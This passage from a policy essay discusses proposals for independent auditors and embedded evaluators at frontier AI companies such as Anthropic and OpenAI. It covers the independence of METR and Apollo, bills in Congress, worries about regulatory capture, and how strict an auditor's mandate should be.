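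A discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would give auditors a stricter mandate. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* says that licensed auditors would review both whether a company follows its own safety framework and whether its precautions are adequate. LawAI notes that CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, would run the system. Reviewing adequacy is important because companies write their own frameworks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's law and another that it wrote for itself. But an auditor who judges adequacy has more discretion and is therefore easier to influence. When state and federal examiners rated banks, their ratings differed most on the quality of management, which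 depended most on judgement.

It is also unclear how an auditor would judge adequacy today. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the audits and risk evaluations in an OpenAI regulatory blueprint rely on methods that do not yet exist.

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a framework that deals more directly with the choice of auditor. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic wants a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that companies can't shop around for the most lenient one. This is the closest of these proposals to the reform that worked in Gujarat. Assignment probably matters more than a rule about fees, because an auditor with a fixed fee still wants to be hired again.

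### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI have also voluntarily let outsiders in. The research nonprofit METR has had six people working inside Anthropic since October 2026. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they have roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but can't access customer data or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing what was removed. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing risks from biological and chemical weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

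Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), by the newsletter writer SE Gyges, argues that METR doesn't meet the standard of independence required of accountants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It takes no cash from the companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding, through another organisation, to a charity whose main donors have invested in Anthropic.

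These ties would be capture through a shared outlook, not bribery. Gyges's stronger point is that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't expel its government supervisor. Gyges wrote this before the two organisations agreed that METR had a right to publish. That right makes it embarrassing for Anthropic to expel METR over an unfavourable report, but doesn't prevent it.

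In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR said it did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported the conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic gave METR much greater access later that year. METR therefore kept its position after at least one unfavourable review, which is some evidence against capture, but it doesn't show what either side would do if a finding threatened to delay an important model.

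In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". In November, the company chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, as saying that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

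Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz explains the terms of the arrangement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it in writing or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, which is a useful safeguard because readers at least learn that something is missing. In its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo warns that such evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

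An evaluator also depends on employees who are willing to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which carried a CNBC story. One said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account. If the account is right, the company can put pressure on the people who inform an overseer instead of on the overseer itself.

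### Amodei's outline and the power to block

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed making these voluntary steps law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and "pacing", or holding back models that are too capable for their safeguards. Amodei rejects a general pause.

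Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) summarises the outline as allowing the embedded evaluators to be government officials or government-licensed private organisations. This arrangement is modelled on bank supervision. The government could also block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The speed limit would stop a much stronger model from helping to build its successors for perhaps 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days Anthropic already waits, and an agency could extend the period.

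The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would also put government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). In September, Senate negotiators considered letting the commerce secretary send government auditors to test companies' products, as Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported. Companies could not choose or dismiss these officials, but the government could.

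Amodei's outline is much stricter than the bill that Anthropic's lobbyists had been showing lawmakers six weeks earlier. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that under this bill, companies could pay their own evaluators, who would have to register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent danger within 72 hours. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, and only a federal judge could order the suspension. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than a rival one in the House of Representatives.

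Requiring a judge protects companies from an overseer who is too strict or acts for political reasons. Anthropic may have had its own experience in mind, since the government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. A judge is also harder to lobby than an agency. However, involving a judge causes delay, which could matter a great deal if the danger really is imminent.

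### Capture by the companies that ask for rules

Critics have long accused Anthropic of seeking "regulatory capture", as Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The phrase covers two objections.

Hot Air argues that an industry-wide system of outside evaluators would amount to Anthropic's friends auditing everybody, because most people with the expertise to evaluate frontier models belong to a movement that Anthropic and its associates helped to build and fund. The article is hostile and offers little evidence that these people would be lenient towards Anthropic or harsh towards its rivals. But the shortage of independent experts is real, and licensing alone won't solve it.

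The other objection is that strict rules will hurt Anthropic's competitors more than Anthropic. Hot Air published a claim that Anthropic's sample legislation defines a frontier model as one that took 10²⁵ computing operations to train. Today's leading models take about 10²⁷, and the laws in California and New York start at 10²⁶, so the rules would cover companies far behind the leaders. Amodei says the regulation Anthropic supports applies entirely or mostly to frontier companies.

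In the lobbying models, an industry wants a lenient overseer, so appointing a stricter one corrects for its influence. If a leading company instead wants strict rules because they hold back its rivals, appointing someone stricter would make the problem worse. The same reasoning favoured a more lenient central banker when the lobbyists were bankers who hated inflation. A government therefore needs to know which way a company is pushing before it can correct for the company's influence. The same company may push for strict rules for others and lenient evaluators for itself.

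### Strict or lenient mandates

Some people think Amodei's outline is far too mild. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Casar argues that slowing down is not enough. Mowshowitz supports much of the outline but asks who would audit the risk assessments and what would happen to a company that failed. He suspects that a company could satisfy any written requirements on paper while ignoring their purpose.

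Others object to giving any official so much power. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but says nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his view that the regulator would be the plan's single point of failure. The models of bribery partly support this worry. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A decision to extend a 90-day wait, or to end it early, could therefore be worth a huge sum to a company or its rivals, and the official who makes it could expect heavy pressure. A fixed waiting period leaves less to lobby for, but it will sometimes be too long or too short.

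Hot Air also argues that strict American rules would not slow Chinese developers. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions.

Much of this disagreement is about how bad a miss is. In the threshold example, one person might think a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and another might think it is 10,000 times as bad. If D is 1, the first would block almost none of the harmless cases and the second would block 96% of them. If D is 3, the first would block 1% and the second 23%. People with very different fears can therefore come much closer to agreeing on a mandate if tests can reliably tell dangerous models from safe ones. The methods for such tests don't exist yet, so for now an auditor's mandate will mostly reflect how much its author fears a miss.
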